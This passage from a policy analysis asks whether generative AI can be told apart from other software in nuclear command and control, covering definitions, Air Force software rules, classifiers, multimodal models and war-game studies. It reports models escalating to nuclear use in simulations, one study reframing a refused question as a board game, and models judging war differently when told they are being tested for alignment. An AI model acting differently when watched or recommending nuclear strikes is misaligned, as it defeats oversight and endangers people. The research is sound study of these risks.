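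| Definition | Alarm threshold | Guidance computer | Tracking filter | Language model that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9401, first sentence alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 9401, every feature required | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Section 238(g) | Arguable | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| EU "AI system", ignoring the military exemption | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
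| House draft, "artificial intelligence model" | No, unless learned from data | No | Not usually | Yes |
| 2023 executive order, "generative AI" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09, "autonomous weapon system" | No | Not by itself | Not by itself | No |

### Rules that require readable code

American nuclear weapons are also subject to rules on "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping them safe, secure and under control. One set is the Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended in August 2022). It applies to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorize or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. "Software" here includes data files and "external parameters" as well as code, so it would presumably include a neural network's weights, the numbers set during training.

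The manual's demands on this software include the following:

- Independent reviewers should find all the source code intelligible and easy to audit, even if another program generated it.
- Developers must trace each safety requirement through the design to the code that meets it.
- The software must not be able to change its own instructions.
- The lowest-level parts that start or pass on critical signals, such as a launch command, must have a single purpose.
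- Software that cancels such a command or makes a weapon safe must not use any algorithm with random execution.

A neural network could pass the rules on predictability. After training, engineers can freeze the weights and run the network so that the same input always gives the same output. The code that runs it may be short, mostly multiplication and addition, and need not modify itself. The manual's preferred check for unused code is to run tests until every statement has executed. That check would reveal little here, because a single input might execute nearly every line.

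The rules on auditing and tracing are much harder for a large network to meet. A reviewer can find the instruction that tells a guidance program when to shut off the engine, but in a large network that decision depends on a huge number of weights, none of which corresponds to a written requirement. For the most sensitive software, reviewers must also verify that the system performs its authorized functions "and nothing else". They cannot do this by trying every input, since even an image of 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has more than 10<sup>240</sup> possible versions. The tracking filter also has too many possible inputs to test individually, but an engineer can use its formula to predict its behavior across whole ranges of them.

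The manual's test is whether a person can read a program and explain what it does, which separates most learned software from most classical software. All three ordinary programs could pass if engineers wrote them carefully. The department expects some weapons to combine readings from independent navigation sensors, a typical job for a Kalman filter, and says the combining software would most likely need the strictest review. However, a tangled hand-written program could fail the test, and a very small learned model, such as a decision tree with five branches, might pass.

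A commercial language model would face further obstacles. Developers may use off-the-shelf software only if they can obtain and fully review its source code. They also cannot send frequent updates straight into nuclear-critical software, because each release needs independent checks. By contrast, for weapons with AI, Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that their autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

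Other parts of the manual govern the human role whatever the type of software. The system must receive two distinct human affirmations before it issues the final signal to launch or release a weapon, although it may then send that signal automatically. Designers should also avoid a system that prearms a weapon unless an operator stops it. In effect, the Air Force wants a human in the loop and considers it bad design to have one only on the loop.

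These rules cover only some of the steps from warning to explosion. They would not normally apply to a model that assesses a missile warning or drafts the President's options. They also do not govern the Navy's submarine missiles, and program offices can seek a deviation from any requirement. The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that an operator supplies the human intent by entering the target data. The manual would therefore not prevent a language model from choosing the target if an officer entered the data.

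The rules may also change. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* announced an update to the four surety standards to account for digital threats. The standards had not changed in substance since 1960. More than 80 specialists met in 2025 to rewrite the Air Force manual, partly to give weapons programs more flexibility, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*.

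## Can generative AI still be told apart when one model does everything?

No single technical test separates all generative systems from all other software, although clear cases, such as a chatbot and a fixed alarm threshold, are easy to tell apart. A multimodal model can now take in an infrared image and return a yes or no, a probability, a written assessment or a command for a machine. If its operators restrict it to reporting "launch" or "no launch", its output looks the same as that of a one-line rule. "Generative" also has an older statistical meaning that covers some very simple detectors. A line based on what a system does once installed, or on how fully engineers can test it, is easier to defend, but neither would separate generative AI from other software.

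### Two meanings of "generative"

In statistics, a generative classifier sorts things into classes by modeling how the data in each class arise. For missile warning, it would contain one description of the sensor readings during a launch, another of the readings at other times, and an estimate of how common launches are. It would then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a launch from a given reading. A discriminative classifier models that probability directly, without describing how the readings arise. Generative classifiers date back at least to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936 (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*).

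Policy writers use "generative" for models that produce new content, such as text or images. The word can also refer to a model that describes how data arise. The two meanings overlap because such a model can also produce more data. For example, someone could use a simple generative classifier to make up realistic sensor readings, though officials would not call the classifier generative AI.

A small example shows how little the statistical difference can matter. Suppose a sensor's readings follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0 when there is no launch and 2 when there is one. Before anyone looks at the sensor, the chance of a launch is 1%. The sensor then reads 3.

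A generative classifier would calculate the chance of a launch in three steps:

1. It starts with the prior odds of a launch, 0.01/0.99. Their natural logarithm is −4.595.
2. It compares how well each bell curve accounts for the reading. The height of each curve is proportional to exp(−(reading − mean)²/2), which gives exp(−0.5) for a launch and exp(−4.5) for no launch. The ratio is e⁴, or about 55, and its logarithm is 4.
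3. It adds the logarithms to get log-odds of −0.595, which correspond to a probability of about 36%.

A reading of 3 is therefore 55 times more likely during a launch than at other times, but launches are so rare that the reading is still more likely to be a false alarm.

A logistic classifier, the standard discriminative method, uses the formula log-odds = a + b × reading. If a is −6.595 and b is 2, it also gives log-odds of −0.595 and a probability of 36% at a reading of 3. The two classifiers agree at every reading because the generative calculation simplifies to the same formula. Both rate a launch as more likely than not when the reading is above about 3.3. A rule that sounded an alarm above that level would raise the same alarms without calculating any probabilities.

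The two formulas match only if the readings have the same variance in both classes, a condition that *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) also sets for a fair comparison. If launch readings varied more than ordinary ones, the generative formula would also include the square of the reading, which the simple logistic formula could not reproduce.

The methods can also differ when engineers have to estimate the numbers from data. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative method that treats each measurement as independent within a class. They proved that logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes when data are unlimited, but that naive Bayes can get close to its own best performance with far fewer examples. This could favor a generative method in missile warning, where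 the records contain almost no real attacks.

Even a modern neural network can be either generative or discriminative. Li and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to recognize toxic online comments. In the discriminative version, they put a label for the class (toxic or not) at the end of each comment, so the network learned to predict the class from the words. In the generative version, they put the label at the beginning, so the network learned to predict the words from the class. The networks were the same size, but the generative one was less accurate overall (80% against 92%) and much more accurate on the group of comments that each network found hardest (61% against 35%).

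Li and colleagues also observe that people now use language models discriminatively, to predict an answer from the context, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. A language model is still a generative model of text as a whole. But a ban on classifiers that are generative in the statistical sense would cover Fisher's 1936 method and might miss a chatbot asked whether a missile was coming.

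### How a multimodal model takes in a signal

A language model processes tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. To make it handle other data, engineers convert those data into tokens too. Zou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *RF-GPT*, did this for radio signals such as Wi-Fi and 5G. Their model works as follows:

1. A standard formula, the short-time Fourier transform, turns the radio wave into a spectrogram, a picture of the signal's strength at each frequency and moment.
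2. Software resizes the picture to 512 by 512 pixels and divides it into 1,296 square patches.
3. An image encoder, already trained on ordinary pictures, converts the patches into lists of numbers and merges them four at a time into 324 tokens.
4. The user's question, also split into tokens, joins the picture's tokens in one sequence.
5. The language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

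Zou and colleagues took a general model that could already process images and text and trained it on about 625,000 questions and answers about simulated signals. Before this training, it correctly identified the wireless technology and the direction of the link about 5% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Afterward, it did so more than 99% of the time. It also matched an ordinary image classifier at extracting details of 5G signals, with 77.0% accuracy against 76.4%. The trained model could extract each detail in response to a different question, while the classifier needed a separate output layer for each one.

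Infrared and radar images can go through the same process. *Earth-OneVision* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for satellite and aerial imagery that handles ordinary photographs, infrared, radar and video, among other inputs. The model can answer a question in words, draw a box around an object or mark the object's exact outline, and it produces all of these as tokens. A box, for example, is a sequence of four tokens for positions in the image. The model answered 81% of the questions correctly on a benchmark of radar images. *RingMo-Agent* (2025), which presents a similar model, labels a single set of infrared and radar images for finding objects, describing the scene and classifying it.

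The conversion can lose information. Some models replace each piece of an image with the closest entry from a fixed list of symbols, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that this discards detail before the main network processes anything. Zou and colleagues' spectrograms also leave out the phase of the wave, which some radar measurements need. A faint missile track could be lost at this stage, and the model might still write a fluent report from the remaining data.

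### From a label to a command

The same model can produce very different outputs, depending on what its operators ask for and what software they attach to it. For example, they might show a multimodal model an infrared image and ask whether it contains a missile launch.

A yes-or-no label comes from restricting the model to two tokens, one for "launch" and one for "no launch". A probability comes from the model's scores for those tokens. If the score for "launch" is 0.595 lower than the score for "no launch", the probability of a launch is 1/(1 + e<sup>0.595</sup>), or 36%. The logistic classifier uses the same conversion, but launches may not actually occur in 36% of such cases. A written assessment comes from removing the restriction and letting the model continue.

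For a model's output to work as a command, a program must carry it out. The clearest examples are in robotics. Engineers make a vision-language-action model by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further to output robot movements. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robotics competition entry built around such a model. For 14 tasks, the team instead handed control to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which could solve some tasks that the team's own model could not.

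GPT-6 Astra can also control a robot without special training. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it camera images and task descriptions, and let it request movements of two robot arms. Across 2,100 simulated trials, it succeeded 22.5% of the time, ahead of all 40 dedicated robot models on the public leaderboard, the best of which scored 19.3%. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in less than 1% of trials with the same setup.

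GPT-6 Astra was best at tasks that depended on understanding instructions and poor at those needing precision. It succeeded in 4% of the precision trials, compared with 20% for the best dedicated model. In tests with real robots, unsafe movements damaged equipment. These results give no reason to trust such a model with anything dangerous, but they show that a model sold for writing and conversation can issue working machine commands. A drafter therefore can't assume that "generative AI" means software that only writes.

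### One launch detector, built four ways

Missile launch detection is a good test of the distinction because engineers could build it with old or new software. The simplest version is a threshold rule, which reports a launch when the infrared signal exceeds a set level. This can work well because a large missile's exhaust plume is so bright in infrared. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) analyzes a design in which sensor noise would trigger the rule in only one test in a million. From a satellite in geostationary orbit, the plume's signal would be about 780,000 times as strong as the noise, so the rule would almost never miss it. But a sensor that tested a million pixels would still produce about one false alarm per sweep on average. That rate also covers only sensor noise, so it excludes false alarms from other sources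 of light, such as the sunlight on clouds that Soviet satellites reported as missile launches in 1983.

A second version adds a tracking filter, which follows a bright spot from one frame to the next, and a Bayesian classifier, which compares the spot's movement and brightness with what a launch or a reflection would produce. *Building Small-Satellites to Live Through the Kessler Effect* (2019) describes a debris detector that uses a similar idea. It treats a hot pixel as a likely object if the pixel stays near its previous position for several frames.

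Engineers could instead train an image classifier on labeled satellite pictures, or limit a multimodal model's answers to "launch" and "no launch". All four detectors would send the same message to the warning center.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has done something close to this for volcanoes. In *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena*, Zilberstein, Candela and Chien (2025) tried several methods of finding volcanic plumes in satellite images, including a threshold rule, naive Bayes, logistic regression and neural networks. Each method took the same image and marked the pixels that belonged to a plume.

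| Method | Share of flagged pixels that were plume | Share of plume pixels found |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 15% | 58% |
| Naive Bayes (generative in the statistical sense) | 58% | 64% |
| Logistic regression (discriminative) | 84% | 49% |
| Best neural network | 93% | 100% |

Volcanic ash looks much like cloud, so a threshold rule should do far better on a missile's plume than it did here. The experiment had only 38 scenes and did not include a multimodal language model, but it shows that engineers can swap one method for another without changing the rest of the system. Militaries also replace warning software from time to time. Space Operations Command, part of the US Space Force, accepted new data-processing software for missile-warning satellites in September 2025. A pledge that depends on the kind of software could start or stop applying after such an update, even if the detector's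 job had not changed.

### Five ways to draw the line

A drafter could distinguish generative AI from other software by its architecture, training, output, generality or computing power. Whether each of the four launch detectors counts as generative depends on which test is used.

| Test | Threshold rule | Filter and Bayesian classifier | Trained image classifier | Multimodal model with two answers |
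|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a transformer or a similar network? | No | No | Sometimes | Usually |
| Did it learn to generate data? | No | In the statistical sense, if fitted to data | Usually not | Yes |
| Does it output new content? | No | No | No | No |
| Can it do many different tasks? | No | No | No | The model can, but the installed detector can't |
| Did training take more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations? | No | No | Rarely | Often |

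Architecture is a poor test of whether AI is generative because engineers use the same kinds of network for different purposes. The image classifiers that Zou and colleagues compared with their language model included transformers. Under such a test, replacing one of these with an older kind of network would change its legal status without necessarily changing its answers. Developers also keep inventing new designs, so a list of architectures would soon be outdated.

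Training is a better guide to what a model might be able to do, but it doesn't settle what the model is for. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues gave Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro a little extra training to measure and label the contents of photographs. If asked to find skateboards, for example, it produces a copy of the scene with every skateboard in yellow, and ordinary software then picks out the yellow pixels. It scored 69.9 on a standard test of labeling street scenes, against 65.2 for a leading specialist model, but a model trained on that test's own type of image scored 84.2. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) found that specialist models still produce sharper depth estimates, while general image generators do better on unusual pictures such as comics.

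If a military used a general-purpose generative model to find missiles, the model would function as a sensor even though it was trained to generate content. An inspector would also need to know how developers produced the model, because its weights don't come with a record of that.

The output test is closest to what policy writers mean, and under it the restricted multimodal model isn't generative. But an operator can lift the restriction by changing a setting, which turns the detector into a model that writes assessments. The test can also cover software that policy writers don't have in mind. A rule-based program that fills in the details of a message such as "Launch detected at 03:12" produces text, as does every warning system that prints its alerts. A drafter would have to explain why this text isn't "new content", probably by reintroducing a test based on training.

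Generality comes in degrees. Zou and colleagues' model can answer many kinds of question, but only about radio signals. They built it from a model that can discuss almost anything, and in their main version they left the image encoder unchanged to preserve its general abilities. Cai and colleagues' model covers nine types of task, all involving images taken from above. Some drafters might call both models general, and others neither. The test still captures an important difference, because a model that can do many tasks, unlike a threshold rule, can take on a new one without anyone rewriting it.

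Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what task a model performs. It also becomes a worse measure of capability as small models improve. Cai and colleagues' model has two billion parameters, the numbers set in training, and often matches or beats models with up to 72 billion. A threshold chosen to catch one year's large models could soon miss small ones that are equally capable.

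Combining the tests would help in the easy cases. A large transformer that was trained to generate text, writes reports and can do hundreds of tasks passes all five, while a threshold rule fails all five. The restricted multimodal model is harder to classify because it passes the tests about its origins but fails those about its use.

### Hybrid systems

Few real systems would consist of a single model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra requested a position for the robot's hand, and conventional software rejected impossible requests, planned a path and sent the motor commands 25 times a second. A warning system could work in the same way, with a language model calling a tracking filter, reading the result and deciding whether to alert an officer. Most of the code would be classical, but the language model would make the judgment. Alternatively, a threshold rule could handle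 all the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to the language model. A rule based on whether a system "contains" generative AI would treat these two designs alike, although the language model has much more influence in the first.

A language model can also write classical code. Roboticists have for years used models to write control programs that then run by themselves. Suppose a model writes the tracking filter for a warning radar. Once installed, the filter involves no neural network, and an engineer can inspect every line. A ban on "using generative AI" in missile warning covers this filter only if "using" includes writing the software. Lin (2025), in an article on AI and nuclear weapons, points out that machine learning is itself still a way of programming computers. The Air Force's safety manual has a more practical test, which is whether reviewers can understand the code, even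 if another program generated it.

In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's answers. A multimodal model might label a million satellite images as "launch" or "no launch", and engineers could then train a small classifier on those labels. Zou and colleagues similarly used a text model with 120 billion parameters to write the questions and answers for their own much smaller model, although the underlying facts came from a signal simulator. The small classifier could inherit the large model's mistakes without containing any part of it. At the extreme, engineers could use the labels to fit a logistic formula with two numbers, such as −6.595 and 2. A rule based on where a system came from might classify these two numbers as generative AI, which would be odd.

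### Lines that might still work

The distinction between generative AI and other AI can still be useful even if some systems are hard to classify. Most proposals for nuclear command would involve a familiar kind of warning software or a language model that summarizes intelligence, rather than anything like the restricted multimodal model. Officials would have no trouble telling the warning software from the language model. Lawyers also work all the time with vague categories that have both clear and hard cases.

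Specialists who distinguish between kinds of AI, however, often separate deep learning from rule-based systems rather than generative AI from everything else. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) says that deep learning, meaning large neural networks, brings different and larger challenges to nuclear command than the rule-based models already in use there. Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also treats rules-based systems as a distinct kind of AI. This division groups the trained image classifier with the multimodal model, whereas a rule for generative AI alone would leave the classifier out because it generates nothing.

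Drafters could instead classify systems by deployed function, meaning what an installed system may output and what happens to that output. All four launch detectors would then face the same requirements, since each sends a one-word warning to the same officers. If someone removed the multimodal model's restriction so that it could write advice for the President, its function would change, and so would the rules that apply to it. Inspectors could check a system's function without knowing how its model was trained, but they would need to make sure operators could not change the settings unnoticed.

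A pledge that defines its scope by function covers only the functions it lists. The Arms Control Association warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI well outside the nuclear system can influence nuclear decisions. It mentions computer vision in Project Maven, a Pentagon program, and language models that help staff define a problem. A list limited to nuclear command software would omit a language model that shaped the intelligence reports reaching the President.

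Another possible dividing line is testability. If a sensor can report only 4,096 values, engineers can test a threshold rule on all of them. They can predict the tracking filter's behavior from its formula, but they can't do this for a large neural network, which also has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Limiting a multimodal model to two answers does not reduce the number of possible inputs, so the restricted model is less like the threshold rule than its output suggests.

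Engineers can still test a neural network on a sample of inputs, but to show with 95% confidence that a detector raises a false alarm on fewer than one image in a million, they would need about three million representative images without a single false alarm. Representative images of a nuclear crisis hardly exist, and accuracy can drop when conditions change. In a satellite-image test by Li and colleagues, an ordinary classifier was right 51% of the time on the kind of data it had trained on, but only 28% of the time for the worst-performing region in later images. Their generative classifier scored higher on both, at 63% and 36%, but it also lost much of its accuracy.

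A line based on testability would separate the threshold rule, the tracking filter and the two-number formula from the image classifier and the multimodal model. That seems sensible, but it isn't the line between generative AI and everything else. Testability also doesn't guarantee safety, because even exhaustive tests can only confirm that a program does what its designers intended. The Soviet designers had checked their algorithm repeatedly before the false alarm of 1983.

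## What are the reasons for and against a separate rule on generative AI?

The main reason for a separate rule is that language models can shape a leader's advice without anyone connecting them to a nuclear system. Staff use them as general office software, and their recommendations can shift with small changes in wording or a change of supplier. The main reason against is that much older machines have caused serious false alarms, and a pledge that named only generative AI might imply that other machines were acceptable. Together, these reasons favor adding extra requirements for generative models to a general promise of human control.

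### What commanders want from AI

Few people in authority seem to want a language model to decide on a nuclear launch. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast had talked to several former heads of US Strategic Command, who were all adamant about keeping a human in the loop. But the speaker said this "isn't really the issue", because AI is spreading into threat identification and decision support.

A rule on generative AI would not cover much of what Strategic Command has said it plans to do with AI. Alice Saltini (2025) reports in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that General Cotton was considering "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernizing NC3. He wanted AI to automate data collection and processing and to speed up sharing with allies, and much of that work can be done without a generative model.

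Some commanders want AI to do more than process data. Futurism, summarizing a Politico report, quotes an expert who has heard senior commanders ask for something that could draw on war-game results during a crisis. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says in the same article that, as far as his organization can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether or how to put AI into NC3.

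A language model suits that request better than older software does. A warning program might report six incoming missiles, while a language model could also explain what the enemy probably intends, set out three options and recommend one. If all of this reads like advice from a trusted adviser, the reader may struggle to tell evidence from guesswork. An article for the Arms Control Association warns that AI in and around nuclear command may create "false confidence" in the information that shapes leaders' view of events.

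A generative AI model could influence a nuclear decision without being installed in a nuclear system. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX have agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified networks for all lawful purposes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. Staff could use one of these models to help prepare a president's options. The model might never face the reviews that nuclear software must pass, because the Pentagon would not have bought it as nuclear equipment.

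### The first simulated crises

There is no record of language models advising leaders in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have tested them in simulated ones. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of three opening scenarios ten times per model.

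All five models escalated, often suddenly, even when the scenario began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to be safe or to follow instructions used them in about 7% of its actions, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional US–China crisis in the Taiwan Strait, then had three OpenAI models simulate such teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not closer to human judgment.

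The simulated teams also hardly argued, which the researchers describe as a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that its players were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A leader who asked such a model to simulate a debate among advisers might therefore get one opinion presented as several.

### Frontier models in 2026

Those models are now obsolete, but tests of newer ones have not removed the concern. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population.

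At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that randomly made some nuclear-level moves more extreme. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. An officer who had tested it only in scenarios without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since the crises with deadlines also had different stakes.

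The 95% figure may slightly overstate how many games included an actual strike, because Payne's threshold also includes threats against cities, which rank above a tactical strike on his scale. More importantly, the rules favored escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, Payne told the models that success "requires decisive nuclear action". He hid the numerical scale from them, but any player, human or AI, might escalate under those conditions.

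A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and wording, and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. But they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

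Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because the first figure counts games and the second counts answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one nuclear use (1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup>). The remaining difference probably comes from Payne's rules and from how each side's moves provoked the other.

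The inconsistency Jensen and colleagues found may matter more than the averages. The same model gave matching answers in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers had set the models to vary their answers somewhat and had shuffled the order of the options. An operator could reduce this variation by making a model always give its most probable answer, but that would only hide how close the alternatives were in probability.

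### The effect of a sentence

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a question changes a model's advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game in which the opponent could not retaliate and launching guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics and said that the country's leaders expected to win. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and scenario 30 times. The table gives the share of runs in which four of the models launched, in English and in Japanese.

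| Model | Launch needed to win | Neither side ahead | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Translation alone does not explain the difference. In a follow-up test of the "already winning" case, Touchent kept the question in English and varied only the language Claude Sonnet was told to reason in. The model launched in 40% of runs with no such instruction, 93% when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. A staff officer could easily add such an instruction without suspecting that it had anything to do with nuclear strategy.

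When Touchent asked models directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several refused, Claude Sonnet in particular, so he presented the choice as a board game. A refusal in an ordinary safety test is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would recommend in a planning exercise.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found a related problem with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. He asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a conventional-sounding "full-scale war" under 32 combinations of costs and benefits. Half of the 12,800 questions began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score dropped.

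The sentence also changed what the models based their answers on. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, whereas civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. If engineers test a nuclear adviser in conditions that are obviously a test, they could therefore approve a model that reasons differently in use. A fixed alarm threshold does not have this problem, since it produces the same result from the same reading whether or not anyone is testing it.

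### What simulations can show

These experiments are good evidence that models' advice on war can be unstable and that models differ greatly, but poor evidence of how likely a real model is to cause a nuclear war. The scenarios are short and artificial, and most leave out things a government would do. Jensen and colleagues offered no option to consult allies, send a private signal or ask for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

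The researchers also tested models as players or advisers, but didn't test how a leader would act on the advice. A president might ignore a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike, or might become more cautious after reading it. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether experts would have been more consistent.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues more broadly that AI does not have the role such studies give it, because there is no training data on fighting a nuclear war and nuclear use will always be a political decision. That is a fair criticism of headlines about chatbots launching missiles, but a political decision still depends on advice, and the lack of data makes a model that gives advice harder to test.

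The main weakness in the case for a separate rule is that none of these studies compares generative AI with older software. Lamparth and colleagues mention that early US military attempts to replace human players in war games with computer models also produced more nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues cite later research that found the same tendency in heavily automated games. The preference for escalation may therefore come from automating war games and not from generative AI in particular. However, staff officers can use a general-purpose model in their real work more easily than they could use the older war-game software.

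### False alarms from ordinary machines

A rule on generative AI would not have applied to the best-known near misses, because none of them involved it. In November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live American warning system and appeared on officers' screens as a real attack. A faulty chip caused another false alarm in June 1980, and sunlight caused one in the Soviet satellite system in 1983.

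Supporters of a separate rule can answer that officers could check these alarms, as in 1980, when they could find out whether the satellites and radars had detected anything. Officers have no comparable sensor for checking a model's claim about an enemy leader's intentions, and the model may give convincing reasons for a false claim. This difference is real, but bomber crews still started their engines in response to the 1980 alarm.

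The history also shows that "in the loop" once meant more than approving an order. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* quotes a description in which people verified and analyzed information from command systems, dealt with technical problems and made launch decisions. A promise in that sense would cover a language model's advice without naming language models, because an officer would have to verify the advice before using it. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), a response to the Lima statement, likewise considers more than whether a human is present when it discusses managing AI risks in nuclear command.

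### A line at deep learning

Saltini has made perhaps the clearest case for treating some kinds of AI differently, though she doesn't base the distinction on whether the AI is generative. Before a 2023 meeting of Non-Proliferation Treaty members, she called for a moratorium on putting neural networks into critical NC3 systems. She wanted all nine nuclear-armed states to join, and the five that the treaty recognizes to start the talks. In her 2025 brief, she wrote that governments should draw "a firm line" between rule-based AI, basic machine learning and advanced techniques such as deep learning.

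She gives four reasons to treat deep learning as a greater risk. The models can confidently produce false outputs, engineers can't fully explain how the models reach an answer, attackers can tamper with their training data or inputs, and developers can't reliably align them with human values. She acknowledges that rule-based software also fails in situations its designers did not foresee.

Her own example shows why "generative AI" would be too narrow a category for these concerns, since the system in it detects missiles and need not generate any content. She imagines a war over Taiwan in 2029 in which an American deep-learning system falsely detects a barrage of submarine-launched missiles. The system has been right about every earlier test launch, and the officers have no time for further checks, so the United States retaliates against an attack that never happened.

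The moratorium also has difficulties. Saltini would keep it until governments had strict criteria for using neural networks or until the models became much more reliable and easier to explain. Governments that wanted the technology might declare early that one of these conditions had been met, while others might never agree. She compares it to the American moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, but other countries can detect a nuclear explosion far more easily than a neural network inside a secret computer.

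Her later brief puts less weight on the technique alone. She writes that risk depends on the model's characteristics, where it is installed, and how much human control and backup it has. By that standard, a neural network that helps schedule maintenance could be safer than a simple rule that can launch missiles.

### What naming one technology could imply

When a text names one thing, lawyers often infer that it deliberately leaves out others. If governments promised to keep generative AI out of nuclear decisions, one of them could later say that the promise did not cover a rule-based launch system. An American official has already described the three-power promise of 2022 as a promise about AI, and a newer pledge on generative AI could encourage an even narrower description.

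Drafters can reduce this risk by stating that the new rule adds to earlier promises rather than replacing them. They could also name generative AI as an example within a wider group, much as the General Assembly did with AI in its resolution on command systems. Neither solution is perfect, because journalists and officials tend to repeat the striking part of a pledge and drop the qualifications.

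Generative systems are technically difficult to tell from others, and suppliers would have an incentive to describe their products as something else to avoid the rule. Any definition of generative AI would also become outdated. Congress could update one each year in the defense act, but nuclear-armed rivals would find it much harder to renegotiate one. A separate rule is therefore easier to defend in national law or purchasing policy than in a joint statement meant to last for decades.

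Differences between models are another reason to be wary of a single category. In Touchent's game, Claude Opus never launched when the strike was unnecessary, while GPT-5.2 nearly always did. A rule that treats both simply as generative AI does not distinguish the model that gives more dangerous advice. This supports testing each model more than it supports having no rule.

### AI that might lower the risk

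Some uses of AI could make nuclear war less likely. In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks, according to a 2026 look back at their article in War on the Rocks. Saltini suggests that AI could detect launch preparations in satellite images or distinguish types of attack. She thinks it is most useful in narrow tasks with human oversight and a backup system.

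For example, a program that compared the changing missile counts of June 1980 with satellite and radar data might have flagged the contradiction before any crew started its engines. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also describes benefits in predicting when equipment needs maintenance and in planning operations. But it warns that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning, and its first of five principles for using AI is meaningful human control.

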